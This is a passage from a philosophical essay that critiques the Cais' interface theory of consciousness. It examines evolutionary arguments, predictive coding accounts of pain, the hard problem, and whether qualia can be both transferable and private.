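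De Weerd and Dung object that evolutionary considerations can't provide this much support without independent evidence about when and why consciousness arose. If someone uses a theory of consciousness to infer when consciousness first appeared, and then counts that date as support for the theory, the reasoning is circular. They think researchers should rely mainly on experiments and observations of humans and other living animals. Evolutionary thinking can still suggest hypotheses and supplement other evidence.

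This criticism applies to the Cais to the extent that their case rests on the coordination problem. They can show that complex bodies needed to coordinate, but the claim that felt experience met that need requires separate support, and Closer To Truth reports no experiment that provides it. The interface is a reasonable hypothesis about what feeling is for, but not yet an established account of how feeling evolved.

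De Weerd and Dung grant for the sake of argument that consciousness has an evolutionary function, so their criticism would apply even if the Cais were right that feelings have effects. They take no position on how far finding the physical or functional basis of consciousness would solve the hard problem.

### Why my pain differs from yours

The Cais add that each body's history makes its experience unique. An input such as a pinprick interacts with everything that has shaped the body so far, producing what they call a "dynamic resonance mode", which no other body can replicate. A nurse who gives injections all day and a boy who once spent a frightening month in hospital may receive the same jab, but it sets off different associations in each of them and feels different.

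This is a sensible explanation of why experiences vary, but being unique doesn't show that something feels. A violin also has its own resonance, shaped by its wood and repairs, and nobody infers that it feels the music. Uniqueness also doesn't explain why an experience belongs to someone. If two people had identical bodies and histories, their pains would feel the same, but each person would still feel only one of them.

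The Cais connect this history to predictive coding, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its input and passes on mainly the differences between the two. Someone climbing stairs in the dark who expects an extra step feels a jolt when the foot comes down, which reflects a prediction error. The Cais define qualia as the "texture" of such errors as they spread through the whole system, and say that an error compels action according to its emotional weight. Past experience shapes predictions, so the same jab produces a different error in the nurse than in the boy.

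The link between pain and prediction error makes lasting pain hard to explain. A man who has had a toothache for a week can predict it very well, but it still hurts. The Cais could answer that the body also has a built-in expectation of being healthy, so the error lasts as long as the damage does. This answer is reasonable, but it makes the error depend less on what the man has learned and more on what all human bodies share.

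The effect of expectations on pain is also a problem for the Cais' proposal. People who expect an injection to be very painful tend to find it more painful, even though a milder jab than they expected should produce an error in the direction of relief. Many researchers who apply predictive coding to consciousness, including Anil Seth, therefore identify experience with the brain's best prediction, not with the error. The Cais' proposal explains why some feelings are urgent better than it explains what every feeling is.

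### Why does it hurt?

The Cais present the interface as a solution to the hard problem. Kuhn included the theory in his catalogue of consciousness theories, but that doesn't support this claim, because he set out to identify and classify theories without verifying or falsifying them.

Many philosophers have argued that even a complete neuroscientific account of the brain would leave felt experience unexplained, as Amy Kind explains in a 2026 entry on qualia in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. The Cais' account seems open to the same charge. It describes a signal that compresses information, reaches every system and compels action, but a signal could apparently do all of this without being painful. In *Doing and Feeling*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad points out that mechanisms that detect and respond to their own internal states, such as burglar alarms, are everywhere.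 A fire alarm in a large building feels nothing, but it reduces heat and smoke in hundreds of rooms to one signal that can release the fire doors, recall the lifts and send everyone outside. The signal coordinates these specialised systems quickly and with very little bandwidth.

The Cais could reply that a fire alarm has no Self. It doesn't maintain its own boundary, it has nothing to lose in the fire, and no history of injuries has shaped its response. These differences show that the interface in a living body is much richer than an alarm. But each thing the alarm lacks is another structure or function, and one can just as easily ask why it should come with a feeling. A bacterium maintains its boundary and has its life to lose, yet it is far from clear that it feels anything.

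A bolder reply is that the hurting is the activity of the interface, as water is H₂O. Once chemists had identified water with H₂O, nobody needed a further explanation of why the two occur together. This reply would fit the Cais' claim that qualia are not made of some immaterial "feeling-stuff", and a physicalist can defend it. But chemistry also explains why a mass of H₂O molecules flows, freezes and dissolves salt. Nothing in the description of a compressed, high-priority signal explains in the same way why it hurts. The Cais would have to say that no such explanation is needed, which would mean rejecting the hard problem they had promised to solve. The identity is also hard to reconcile with their non-reductive physicalism, unless they treat the interface itself as a higher-level process.

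### Can a feeling be both shared and private?

On the Cais' account, other minds can use a viable crevasse, and the compressed meaning is "transferable". But they also call qualia "non-replicable" and identify the crevasse with the structure that a body's history has built up. If a woman's pain is a crevasse, others should be able to use it, but they can't have it if it is a unique response of her body.

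The same problem arises within her own experience. A crevasse is a repeatable unit, but her history grows with every headache, so on a strict reading no two of her headaches are the same.

The Cais may mean that the signal is transferable only within a body, from the nervous system to the immune and hormonal systems, while the response as a whole can't be replicated in another body. This reading is consistent, but it uses "transferable" differently from their account of culture, where crevasses pass between people.

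A better solution is to separate the meaning from the feeling. When a boy touches a stove and screams, his sister learns the meaning "avoid this" without being burned or feeling his pain. Gottlob Frege drew a similar distinction in 1892 with the example of people looking at the moon through a telescope. The image inside the telescope is available to anyone who looks, like the meaning "avoid this", but each observer's retinal image is private, like the boy's pain.

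On this reading, only the meaning is a crevasse in the full sense, and the feeling is how one body registers it. The Cais would then have to give up the idea that consciousness consists entirely of crevasses, because the felt part would be something else.

The Cais could instead stop requiring that feelings be transferable. Arsiwalla (2024), in *Qualia and the Formal Structure of Meaning*, also proposes that the felt content of experience is meaning, but meaning that the subject attributes and that is intrinsic to the experience. Other people need not be able to use meaning of this kind. The Cais could then still call a pain a crevasse, but it would no longer be the kind of thing that makes up culture in their theory.
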